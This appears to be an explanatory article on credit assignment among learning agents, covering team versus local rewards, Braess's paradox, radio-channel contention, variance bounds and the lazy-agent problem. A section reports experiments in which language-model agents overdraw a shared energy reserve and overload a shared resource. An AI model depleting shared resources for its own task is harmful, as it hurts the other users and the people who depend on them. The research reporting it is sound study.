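# Credit assignment among many learning agents: why private rewards are hard to align with a global objective

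## What does each agent try to do, and what can it not see?

Credit assignment among learning agents is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a result they produced together. It arises when many robots or computer programs learn at the same time and are scored as a group by a single number. Engineers face it when they design teams of exploration vehicles, route data through a network or set several AI programs to work on one task. Each agent learns from a reward, and the designer chooses what that reward measures. A badly chosen reward can lead the agents to repeat, block or undo one another's work. If the designer takes the obvious remedy and rewards every agent for the group's result, each agent has trouble finding out what effect its own behaviour had. The problem belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that borrows heavily from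 game theory and economics.

### Agents, rewards and the global objective

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a program that routes data. Its policy is the rule that maps the state it perceives to actions, usually with a probability for each one (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*). In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error, without being told which action was right. It observes, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely.

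When several agents share an environment, the outcome depends on the joint action, which is the list of every agent's action. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that in most formulations the agents act simultaneously, so no agent can adapt its choice to the others' current actions.

The global objective, G, called "world utility" in older papers, is a single number that scores the combined result of all the agents' actions. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, give examples such as the total traffic a data network carries or the total scientific information a team of vehicles gathers. Each agent i controls only its own action, a_i. The actions of all the other agents are written a_-i, so the score is G(a_i, a_-i).

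Each agent learns to increase its private reward, which older papers call its "private utility" or "payoff utility". The designer can choose any function for this reward. A local reward counts only what happens at or near the agent. A team reward gives every agent G. Designers often settle for the team reward because, as Huh and Mohapatra observe, a single shared score can be trivial to define even when a suitable score for each agent is hard to find.

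### Two robots and two sites

Two survey robots each choose between site A, whose data are worth 10, and site B, whose data are worth 4. Each site counts once, even if both robots visit it. With Robot 1's choice written first, the global objective G has the values G(A, B) = G(B, A) = 14, G(A, A) = 10 and G(B, B) = 4.

Suppose the designer uses the team reward, so each robot receives G at the end of the day and no other information. Over four days, all four combinations occur.

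| Day | Robot 1's choice | Total, G | Robot 2's choice | G if Robot 1 had gone to the other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14 | B | 4 |
| 2 | A | 10 | A | 14 |
| 3 | B | 14 | A | 10 |
| 4 | B | 4 | B | 14 |

Robot 1 can learn only from the first three columns. It went to A on both day 1 and day 2, but the total fell from 14 to 10. It cannot tell whether site A became poorer or Robot 2 went somewhere else. It received a reward of 14 on days 1 and 3, but it contributed 10 of that on day 1 and only 4 on day 3. On day 2 it received 10, although the total would have been the same if it had stayed at base, because Robot 2 was also collecting the data from A.

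The last column shows whether a choice was good. Going to A was right on day 1 and wrong on day 2. Each entry is a counterfactual that describes what would have happened if one agent had acted differently while the others did exactly what they did. Each day happens only once, so nobody observes these numbers and someone has to calculate or estimate them.

A robot that knew the value of both sites and the counting rule could infer its partner's choice from the total. A learning robot starts without that knowledge. Even if it knew the rule, it could infer less from the total in a large team, because many combinations of choices can add up to the same total.

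Misplaced credit can also reinforce a bad action. Maisonhaute and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two agents collect resources on a grid and share a reward of 1 for every item. One agent sees an item and walks away from it just as its partner picks up another. Because the shared reward is positive, the first agent may become more likely to walk away again. A single misleading reward does limited harm, and the error averages out over many trials if the partner's successes are unrelated to the first agent's moves. But the agent then needs many trials to learn what one accurate measure of its contribution would have shown immediately.

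Such learning may settle at a Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can raise its own private reward by changing only its own action. Under the team reward, the robots have two equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A). The joint action (A, A) is not one, because either robot could raise its reward from 10 to 14 by moving to B while the other stayed at A. If both moved, they would get 4. The definition depends only on private rewards, so under a different reward the robots could be in equilibrium at a joint action that scores badly on G.

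### Where the problem came from

The credit-assignment problem is older than multi-agent learning. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961 for machines that learn to play games or write programs. A chess program gets the result at the end of the game, but a win may depend on a vast number of decisions, and the program needs a way to divide the credit among them. Minsky thought the simplest scheme, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, would work only where the decisions are largely independent.

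One of Minsky's examples was R. M. Friedberg's failed attempt to build a system that could learn to write very simple programs. The system generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it, and noted whether it succeeded. After a success, it made the individual instructions more likely to appear again. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the system learned very little from rewarding each one separately for the success of the whole program.

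Researchers later divided Minsky's problem in two. Temporal credit assignment means judging which actions in a sequence mattered, and structural credit assignment means judging how much each of several agents contributed to a shared outcome. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, illustrate the difference with two games. A checkers player who has won may not know which moves helped and which hurt. In robot soccer, a learning algorithm has to judge how much one player contributed to the team's win.

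The temporal problem has several well-developed solutions. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, showed how a learner can compare each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the final result. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. The method then raises the forecast for days that resemble Monday, before Saturday's weather is known. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the idea in 1959, correcting its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the position that followed.

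This works because the decisions come one after another. But the two robots choose at the same moment, so there is no intermediate prediction between one robot's choice and the other's. The two problems are still mathematically close. Agogino and Tumer recast one agent's sequence of decisions as a team in which every state has its own small learner and all of them choose at once.

*Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems* (Barto and Anderson, 1985) described an early version of the structural problem in neural networks. It treated the elements of a network as self-interested agents on a team, a view it credited to A. Harry Klopf. The environment scores the whole network's behaviour, and every element receives that one score. Barto and Anderson pointed out that even a task with no randomness will look random to a single element, because the score also depends on what the other elements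 did. The task will also seem to change over time, because the other elements are learning. They expected that if every element could improve under these conditions, the network would tend to improve too.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, were less confident that one shared score would be enough. They worked at NASA and had in mind systems such as satellite constellations, which are too large for a single learner to run. Ten agents with ten possible actions each have ten billion joint actions, more than one learner can try. If each agent has its own learner, each learner has only ten actions to try, but it learns from a result that it only partly caused.

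Wolpert and Tumer therefore assumed that the agents would be good at raising their own rewards, and asked which private rewards would then lead to a high value of G. They described this as an inverse problem, in which the designer starts from the desired result and has to find rewards that produce it. Game theory and ecology mostly work in the other direction, starting from given agents and predicting what they will do together.

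### Three ways for a team to fail

*Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, 2002) lists problems that can arise when agents are poorly coordinated. The agents may do useless repetitive work, pursue their private goals at cross-purposes, or interfere with one another's ability to contribute.

When both robots visit A, they duplicate work, like two people in one household who each buy milk on the way home. The second carton adds nothing, even though each person acted sensibly.

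Agents are at cross-purposes when one of them undoes another's gain. For example, if one person in a shared office keeps turning up the heating and another keeps opening a window, the temperature stays roughly the same all day despite their efforts.

Interference means that agents block one another before any of them has made a gain that another could undo. For example, if one removal crew is carrying a sofa up a narrow stairwell while another is carrying a wardrobe down, neither can pass, although either crew would have finished alone.

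### Wrong direction and weak signal

Any of these failures may come from one of two different faults in the private rewards. An agent may receive a higher reward for doing something that lowers G. Or its reward may be aligned with G but vary so much for reasons other than the agent's own actions that the agent cannot learn from it.

The robot example illustrates both. Suppose first that the designer rewards each robot with the value of the site it visits. With Robot 1 at A and Robot 2 at B, G is 14. Robot 2 can raise its reward from 4 to 10 by moving to A, but this lowers G to 10. The reward therefore encourages a move that reduces G, and a more capable learner will make that move sooner.

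Under the team reward, the same move lowers Robot 2's reward from 14 to 10 along with G, which correctly discourages the move. But Robot 2's reward also changes whenever Robot 1 moves, and it cannot separate the two effects on a given day. This is a minor problem in a team of two, but Wolpert and Tumer argue that in a large team the effects of everybody else's actions swamp the effect of one agent's own, so the agent learns poorly or not at all.

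An observer who finds both robots at A cannot tell which fault is the cause. Robots that receive the site's reward go there because of that reward, while robots that receive the team reward may go there because they have not yet learned better. To find out, the observer can change one robot's action, keep the other's fixed, and check whether the first robot's private reward moves in the same direction as G. The result matters for the repair because more training can help an agent pick out a weak signal but cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong action.

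Tumer and colleagues call a private reward "aligned" if it rises only when G improves, and "learnable" if an agent can discern the effect of its own actions in it. They treat these as separate requirements. The team reward is aligned by construction but may be very hard to learn from.

### How this differs from dealing with people

Economists have long studied a related problem, called mechanism design, which asks what rules will lead self-interested people to a good joint result. People already have their own interests and may misstate them, so much of the field concerns arrangements, such as auctions, that give them a reason to be honest. Legislators also have to work with existing interests. Tumer and colleagues give the example of insider trading, which can enrich a trader while hurting the economy, but becomes unattractive once it can lead to prosecution.

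A designer of artificial agents has more freedom. Wolpert and Tumer write that the "entire 'psychology'" of the agents is at the designer's disposal. The robots have no preference for A or B until somebody writes a reward that gives them one, and they have no private preferences to conceal. The designer therefore doesn't need auctions or other ways of getting agents to report their preferences truthfully.

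Mechanism design typically takes people's preferences as given and looks for suitable incentives, while a reinforcement learner has to discover from a stream of rewards which actions serve it. Tumer and colleagues call this a gap in mechanism design, because an incentive may be correct and still be too hard for the agent to learn from. Honesty does not solve this problem, since nobody in a real survey knows beforehand what each site holds. A perfectly truthful robot could report where it went and what it found there, but not what the team would have achieved if it had gone somewhere else.

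## How can agents that each earn more leave the whole worse off?

The easiest private reward to compute for a survey robot is a local reward equal to the value of the site it visited. Computing it requires no knowledge of the other robot and no estimate of what would otherwise have happened. It is also easy to learn from, because it depends only on the robot's own choice. But it can reward a robot for lowering G, as in the move from B to A.

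### Two robots at one site

Under this reward, each robot receives the full value of its site even if the other robot goes there too.

| Robot 1, Robot 2 | Robot 1's reward | Robot 2's reward | Sum of rewards | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| B, A | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| A, A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B, B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Each robot earns more at A whatever the other does, so both soon learn to go there, and (A, A) is the only Nash equilibrium. Their rewards total 20, the most that these rewards allow, but the global objective G is 10 instead of 14. The total exceeds G because both robots are rewarded for the same data, which G counts only once.

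Making the rewards add up to G, so that nothing counts twice, is not enough to align them with G. If the robots split the value of a shared site, each still earns 5 at A and only 4 at B. Tumer and colleagues give another example, in which the first agent to reach a token takes its full value, so the rewards always add up to G. Two agents stand on a row of six squares and can each make two moves. A token worth 10 lies between them, and a token worth 5 lies on the far side of agent 2. The best plan is for agent 1 to take the 10 and agent 2 the 5, for a total of 15. But agent 2 is only one step from the larger token. By taking it, agent 2 raises its own reward from 5 to 10, cuts agent 1's from 10 to 0 and lowers G from 15 to 10. Agent 1 cannot reach the other token in two moves, so neither agent can then improve its reward by changing course alone.

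The same researchers trained ten agents to collect tokens on a grid of 100 squares, with ten moves in each round. When each agent was rewarded only for the tokens it picked up itself, the team did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all headed for the most valuable tokens. Very small teams did acceptably under this reward, but results fell quickly as the team grew.

Part of that failure came from how the agents learned. In *COllective INtelligence with Sequences of Actions*, 't Hoen and Bohte repeated the experiment with the original learning rate, which sets how far an agent adjusts its estimates after each reward. That rate started high and shrank slowly, and the agents got a similarly poor score of about 0.4 out of 1. With a small fixed rate, agents under the same selfish reward reached about 0.8. The grid had a large cluster of tokens in one corner, so agents that all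 headed there could still find something to collect.

't Hoen and Bohte then designed a harder grid, with tokens of different values along the edges and just enough moves for the team to collect them all if each agent chose a different one. The selfish agents peaked briefly at about 0.5 because they competed for the valuable tokens and neglected the less valuable ones. A local reward therefore hurt the team's performance much more when the task required the agents to spread out.

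### A new road that slows every driver

Drivers can slow one another down even when they aren't competing for the same reward. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey take longer, even though every driver picks the quickest route.

In the usual illustration, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 65 minutes (20 on the narrow road and 45 on the wide one), and nobody can save time by changing routes.

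Now a planner opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes, and crossing it takes no time. A driver can start on the northern narrow road, cross the link and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to try this arrives in just over 40 minutes. The table shows what happens as others follow, assuming the northern drivers switch before the southern ones.

| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by the northern route | Minutes by the southern route | Average for all drivers |
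|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 65 | 75 | 66.25 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 65 | 85 | 72.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 73.75 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 80 |

The link is the quickest choice in every row, whatever order people switch in. A driver who takes it swaps a wide road, which takes 45 minutes, for a narrow one, which takes at most 40 even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so every switch saves the driver at least five minutes. Yet when everyone has switched, the journey takes 80 minutes instead of 65, and anyone who goes back to an old route needs 85.

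The loss comes from the delay each driver causes others. The first driver to switch saves about 25 minutes and delays 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total, so the switch benefits the drivers as a group. The last driver saves only 5 minutes and delays 3,999 others by about 40 minutes in total. Each driver compares only their own travel times, so both have the same reason to switch.

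The original example, available in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), has the same structure with smaller numbers. At a flow of 6 units, the travel time is 83 without the link and 92 with it. At a flow of 2, all the traffic uses the link, which is the best arrangement. At a flow of 20, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the link, so it does no harm. A designer who tested the network only in very light or very heavy traffic would miss the problem.

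### Ten senders on one channel

On a shared radio channel, agents can block one another completely. Suppose time is divided into slots and n senders always have a message waiting. In each slot, every sender transmits with probability p. A message gets through only if nobody else transmits in that slot, because simultaneous messages destroy one another.

A given sender succeeds with probability p·(1−p)^(n−1), the chance that it transmits while the other n−1 stay silent. Adding this up over all the senders gives the channel's throughput, the average number of messages delivered per slot:

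n·p·(1−p)^(n−1)

If p is very low, most slots are empty, and if it is very high, most contain a collision. The best common value for n senders is p = 1/n. For ten senders, this is 0.1 and gives a throughput of 0.387. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) gives a throughput of 0.444 for three senders and 0.370 for a hundred, and the figure approaches about 0.368 as the number of senders grows. Because the senders have no way to take turns, they waste more than half the slots even at the best value of p.

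Now suppose each sender's private reward is the number of its own messages that get through. Its chance of success in a slot is its own p multiplied by the chance that all the others are silent. It controls only p, so it does best by setting p to 1. If the other nine stay at 0.1, a sender that moves from 0.1 to 1 increases its deliveries tenfold, from 0.039 per slot to 0.387. The others now deliver nothing. Total throughput is still 0.387, because that sender has gained exactly what the others lost. But if a second sender does the same, the two collide in every slot and throughput falls to zero.

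Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha*, call this outcome "network collapse" and show that transmitting in every slot is never worse for a sender than any other choice, though sometimes no better. Once one sender always transmits, the rest deliver nothing whatever they do. It would therefore also be an equilibrium for one sender to transmit in every slot while the other nine stay silent, and every slot would then deliver a message. But the reward gives the other nine no reason to stay silent. If all ten learn at once from the same starting point, each gains by transmitting more often, and throughput falls from 0.387 at p = 0.1 to 0.268 at 0.2 and 0.010 at 0.5.

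### The effect that the reward leaves out

In all of these examples, an agent's action affects what the others add to G, but the agent's own reward doesn't include that effect. Economists call such an effect an externality. If G is the sum of the private rewards, one agent's move changes G by the change in its own reward plus the changes in the others' rewards. The agent learns only from its own reward, so it will make a move that raises that reward by 5 and lowers the others' rewards by a total of 40, even though G falls by 35.

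The robot example differs slightly because Robot 2 does not reduce Robot 1's reward by joining it at A. But Robot 2 collects data that the team already has and gives up the data at B, and its reward accounts for neither.

One remedy is to charge each agent for its effect on the others. Canzian and colleagues analyse a price that rises with a sender's transmission probability. This price can make it worthwhile to transmit less often, but the designer has to know how much each user values getting messages through. When the users are people or companies, the network also needs a secure way to collect the money. A designer of artificial agents can subtract the charge from the reward, but still has to work out how large it should be.

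Before repairing a reward, the designer can check it as in the robot example, by changing one agent's action while the others stay fixed. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) give the exact condition behind this test in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. A set of private rewards is aligned, or "factored" in their terms, if, whenever two situations differ only in what one agent does, that agent's private reward is at least as high in the first as in the second exactly when G is.

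The change in the agent's reward and the change in G should therefore have the same sign. The table applies this to one move from each example. For the drivers, G is the total time saved across all of them.

| Change by one agent | Change in its own reward | Change in G |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 moves from B to A while Robot 1 is at A | +6 | −4 |
| The last of 4,000 drivers starts using the link | +5 minutes | −35 minutes |
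| One of ten senders goes from p = 0.2 to 0.3 while the rest stay at 0.2 | +0.013 | −0.017 |

One pair of opposite signs proves that the reward is misaligned, but matching signs prove much less unless the designer has checked every case. For example, if Robot 1 is at B, Robot 2's move from B to A raises its reward by 6 and G by 10, so the reward looks sound. Robot 1 will be at B about half the time when the robots choose at random, but never once they are trained, because both then go to A. The test is therefore worth running on the agents' learned behaviour as well as their initial behaviour. It also requires calculating G for an action that no agent took, which is easy in a simulator and much harder outside one.

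It matters that only one agent changes at a time. Wolpert and colleagues consider a weaker condition, that any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise G. Every set of rewards that adds up to G meets this condition, but it still permits the token grab and the traffic jam because it doesn't restrict moves that help one agent and hurt others. Wolpert and colleagues tried three kinds of rewards in a simulation of people choosing which night to visit a bar, and the rewards that added up to G produced the worst results.

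Local rewards are harmless when the agents' effects on G are separable, meaning that G is a sum of parts that each depend on only one agent's action, and each agent's reward is its own part. When an agent changes its action, its reward and G then change by the same amount. Two robots that survey different valleys meet this condition. The original robots would too if a second visit to a site were worth as much as the first, for instance because the scientists wanted two independent measurements. G would then be 20 when both robots went to A, so the same rewards that were misaligned with the original G would lead both robots to the right choice.

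A local reward can be aligned with G without full separability. Suppose that a second visit to A yields 6 units of new data and a second visit to B yields nothing. A robot that leaves B to join its partner at A then adds 6 to G and removes 4. Its reward rises by 6 and G by only 2, but both rise, so the robot correctly learns to move. The local reward becomes misaligned only when the second visit to A adds 4 or less, because the move then no longer raises G.

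### Language models and a shared reserve

Overuse of a shared resource, which economists call the tragedy of the commons, is the best-known result of such rewards. Each user gets the whole benefit of taking more, while all the users share the resulting harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose AI agents share a pool of credits for online services that resets daily. An agent that uses many credits for its own task leaves fewer for the others.

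In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) measured how language models behave in a similar position. Four copies of one model each managed one user's electricity supply, which had a surplus by day and a shortage by night. The agents could store their surplus privately, give some of it to a shared reserve, cut flexible demand or draw on the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. They warned the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but didn't ask them to preserve it. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

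The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full. Like a fish stock, it refilled fastest when half full and more slowly when nearly empty or nearly full. After using their own supplies, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each night. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled, so that the agents' combined need ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the most the reserve could replace in a round. They ran each setting ten times, for 24 rounds per run, with each of three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

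They scored each run by its reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. They also calculated what purely self-interested users would do, depending on how much weight those users gave to the future. A weight of 0.95 means each round counts for 95% as much as the one before.

| Need relative to peak renewal | Models' average reserve gap | Self-interested users, weight 0.90 | Self-interested users, weight 0.95 |
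|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 to 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover their needs but overdrew it when renewal could not. In the scarcest setting, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times the peak rate of renewal. By rounds 5 to 7 the reserve was less than half full, and at that level further withdrawals also slow its recovery. The agents then had to buy more electricity from the grid, and the reserve lost some of its capacity. They could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or taking less. A calculation that maximised the whole group's service, with a weight of 0.95, kept the reserve at least half full in every setting.

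The last column shows that users who cared only about themselves would also have preserved the reserve if they gave enough weight to their own later supply. The models behaved more like the impatient users in the column before it. Ignoring the harm to others was therefore not enough to cause the depletion, and the results do not separate its effect from that of short-sightedness. The models received their goal as a written instruction and did not learn from a reward during the experiment, so the study doesn't show that training on a local reward caused the depletion. It does show that several agents, each following a reasonable instruction to look after itself, can run down a resource that all of them need.

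Agents can also overload a resource when using it now leaves no less for later. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports experiments in which language models shared a resource of limited capacity without communicating. Large models exceeded the limit 72.5% of the time, compared with 31.25% for four agents flipping coins over a resource with room for two. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in more than model size. Overload may also occur because agents that reason alike make the same choice at once, even when each would have preferred to avoid the crowd. The study suggests that where overload is dangerous, it may be safer for each agent to try the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. For a channel that can carry one message at a time, this probability is 1/n, the same value that gives the ten senders their best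 throughput.

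## Why is it not enough to reward every agent for the global result?

The team reward is always aligned with G, so it removes the conflicts of interest described in the previous section. A sender no longer gains by transmitting in every slot, because total throughput stays at 0.387. The last driver to switch to the new link now sees a loss of 35 minutes, the increase in total travel time for all drivers, instead of a saving of five.

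But that driver would have to notice 35 minutes in a total of about 320,000, which also changes whenever any of the other 3,999 drivers does something different. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options, which give employees a reason to help the company but usually work better in small companies. In a large company, employees struggle to see how their own work affects the share price.

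### One agent among a hundred

A simple case shows how quickly the problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose each of n agents has two actions, one that adds 1 to G and one that adds nothing. One agent has to find out which of its actions adds 1, but it sees only G, and the other agents choose their actions at random with equal probability.

Each of the other agents contributes a variance of 1/4, for a total of (n−1)/4. With 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 5, so the agent has to detect a difference of 1 in a total that typically moves by 5 in either direction because of the other agents.

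The agent can average out this noise by trying each action m times and comparing the two average values of G. The true difference between them is 1, and the standard error of the measured difference is √((n−1)/(2m)). For the true difference to equal two standard errors, the agent needs

m = 2(n−1)

trials of each action. That makes 198 trials of each for 100 agents, or 396 in total. If the agent could see its own contribution, a single trial would settle the matter.

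All 100 agents can learn from the same 396 trials, since each varies its action independently. But each agent still has about a 2% chance of picking the wrong action, so about two of them probably will. Dividing G by the number of agents doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

The noise falls as the other agents explore less. If each of them already takes its useful action 90% of the time, the agent needs 72 trials of each action instead of 198. Learning from a team reward is therefore hardest at the start, when every agent is still exploring.

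### A limit that applies to any learner

A cleverer method than comparing averages might need fewer trials, but *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves that no method can avoid the problem entirely if it learns only from the global reward.

Their construction is almost the same as the example above. Each of n agents makes one choice between two actions, and a coin toss decides in advance which of the two is right. The right action always earns 1 and the wrong one always earns 0. The learner may choose any combination of actions for the agents, but after each trial it sees only the average of their rewards.

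The proof is a counting argument. In one trial, the average can take only n+1 values, because the number of agents that chose correctly is between 0 and n. After m trials, the learner has seen one of at most (n+1)^m sequences of results. A learner that makes no random choices always gives the same answer after the same sequence, so it can give at most (n+1)^m different answers.

Any one of those answers is unlikely to be good. Because coin tosses decided the right actions, an answer fixed in advance gets about half of them right. The chance that it gets at least 90% right is no more than e^(−0.32n). If the learner has too few possible answers, the chance that even one of them is good remains below a quarter. To avoid this, the number of trials must satisfy

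m ≥ (0.32n + log ¼) / log(n+1)

where the logarithms are natural ones. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to learners that make random choices.

The table compares this minimum with two simple methods. The first is the comparison of averages described above. In the second, a coordinator changes one agent's action at a time and keeps the others fixed, which works here because the rewards contain no randomness.

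| Agents | Comparing averages | Changing one agent at a time | Bagnell and Ng's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 396 | 101 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3,996 | 1,001 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 39,996 | 10,001 | 348 |
| 100,000 | 399,996 | 100,001 | 2,780 |

Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, and write that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. Their full formula gives a guaranteed minimum of only about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years. The figures differ because they summarise the minimum as "n", in a notation that leaves out constants and logarithms. The full formula multiplies 100,000 by 0.32 and divides the result by the logarithm, which is about 11.5.

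Bagnell and Ng showed that if the learner can see each agent's reward separately, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. In one of their experiments, the right action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. An agent that sees its own reward can try one action repeatedly and check whether it is rewarded more than half the time. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials make up for many more agents. A standard bound shows that 43 trials are enough for 100 agents to all choose correctly with 95% probability, and 81 are enough for 100,000 agents.

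This result requires G to be an average of local rewards and each neighbourhood to contain only a few agents. The learner also has to know which agents affect one another and explore every local situation often enough. Bagnell and Ng's learner then builds a model from all the local data and looks for the policy with the best global result, which may take a lot of computation.

The learner in the proof thus uses local rewards as information, rather than having each agent pursue its own. Bagnell and Ng also tested agents that pursued only the rewards in their own neighbourhood, in a simulated network where a computer is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. These agents needed about the same number of examples at every network size tried, up to more than 100 agents, while the number needed under the global reward grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. But nothing guaranteed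 that the agents with local rewards would reach the best joint result, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Updates that are right on average

Many current methods learn by following a policy gradient. A policy contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the gradient is the direction of change in them that raises the expected reward fastest. An agent usually cannot calculate this direction, so it estimates it from trials. After each trial, the agent makes the action it took more likely, by an amount that depends on the reward.

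For example, suppose the two survey robots both receive the team reward G. Each robot chooses site A with probability 0.5 and has one parameter that controls this probability. With the usual choice of parameter, each trial gives the robot a push of G/2 towards the action it took. The last column shows the push after subtracting a baseline of 10.5, the average G, from the reward.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | G | Push on Robot 1 towards A | Push with baseline |
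|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | +5 | −0.25 |
| A | B | 14 | +7 | +1.75 |
| B | A | 14 | −7 | −1.75 |
| B | B | 4 | −2 | +3.25 |
| Average | | 10.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

The average push of 0.75 towards A is correct, because A brings an average G of 12 and B an average of 9 while Robot 2 chooses at random. But individual pushes range from −7 to +7, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. The baseline leaves the average unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to 1.9. It cannot remove the variation caused by Robot 2's random choices, so half the trials still push Robot 1 the wrong way.

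Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that this average is right for the whole team. If every agent follows its own gradient estimate from the shared reward, the updates are identical at every step to those of a single controller adjusting all the agents' parameters together. This works because the agents choose independently, so each agent's parameters affect only the probability of its own action. The agents do not need to know what the others chose, but they must learn at the same time.

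However, the single controller would have the same noise and would also stop at any local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. So several agents learning at once can still settle on a poor joint policy.

The noise in the updates depends on the task. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if all of them choose 1. The chance that a single trial gives a gradient estimate pointing in the right direction is 0.5^N, or one in 1,024 for ten agents and about one in a million for twenty.

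The remaining trials earn no reward, so they produce no update rather than one in the wrong direction. Lowe and colleagues first state the result for a slightly different reward, which the team also earns if everyone chooses 0. When agents start out equally likely to choose 0 or 1, neither direction is better under that reward, because both forms of agreement are equally good. Their proof therefore uses the version in which the team earns the reward only if everyone chooses 1.

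The signal-to-noise ratio gets worse as agents join this team. The variance of the estimate falls, because almost every trial gives the same result, zero, but the average update shrinks faster. For the average update to equal two standard errors, the team needs 4(2^N − 1) trials, or about 4,000 for ten agents and 4 million for twenty. When G is a sum of separate contributions, the corresponding numbers are 36 and 76. Lowe and colleagues call their example "somewhat artificial", but it shows why a team reward is especially hard to learn from when the team succeeds only if every agent does its part.

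Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived a more general limit on the noise. They compared an agent that learns from the value of the whole team's joint action with an idealised one that knows the average result of each of its own actions. The extra variance in the first agent's gradient estimate is at most

(n−1)·(εB)² / (1−γ²)

Here ε is the largest advantage of any agent's action, meaning the most that an action can raise or lower the expected result compared with that agent's usual behaviour. B measures how sharply the policy responds to its parameters, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The formula gives an upper limit on the noise that grows in proportion to the number of other agents, though the noise may not reach that limit in every task. Kuba and colleagues also showed that the limit no longer depends on n if each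 agent subtracts the result expected from its own alternative actions while the others' actions stay fixed.

Later measurements show that the noise also grows in practice. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) used a game in which every agent picks one of several resources and all share the cost of congestion. The game is simple enough that they could calculate the exact gradient and measure how far the estimates strayed from it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, so it grew about 640 times larger with 300 times as many agents.

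The same growth appears when agents act one after another and can see the earlier choices. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared reward with separate estimates of each agent's contribution, using test problems with a known correct credit. With 16 agents, the separate estimates had an error 30 times lower. With ten agents, the separate estimates reduced the reward lost during learning by 18%. Much more accurate credit may therefore improve the team's reward only modestly.

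### How an agent becomes lazy

Besides slowing learning with noise, a team reward can cause one agent to stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They found it when a single learner controlled two agents in simple maze games. One agent became active and useful while the other did little.

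Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-player football team that shares a reward for each goal. If one player happens to become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting.

Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. If the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team's expected score from that attack falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Because the weaker player is also rewarded for its teammate's goals, it learns to pass and never gets the practice that might have made it a second good scorer.

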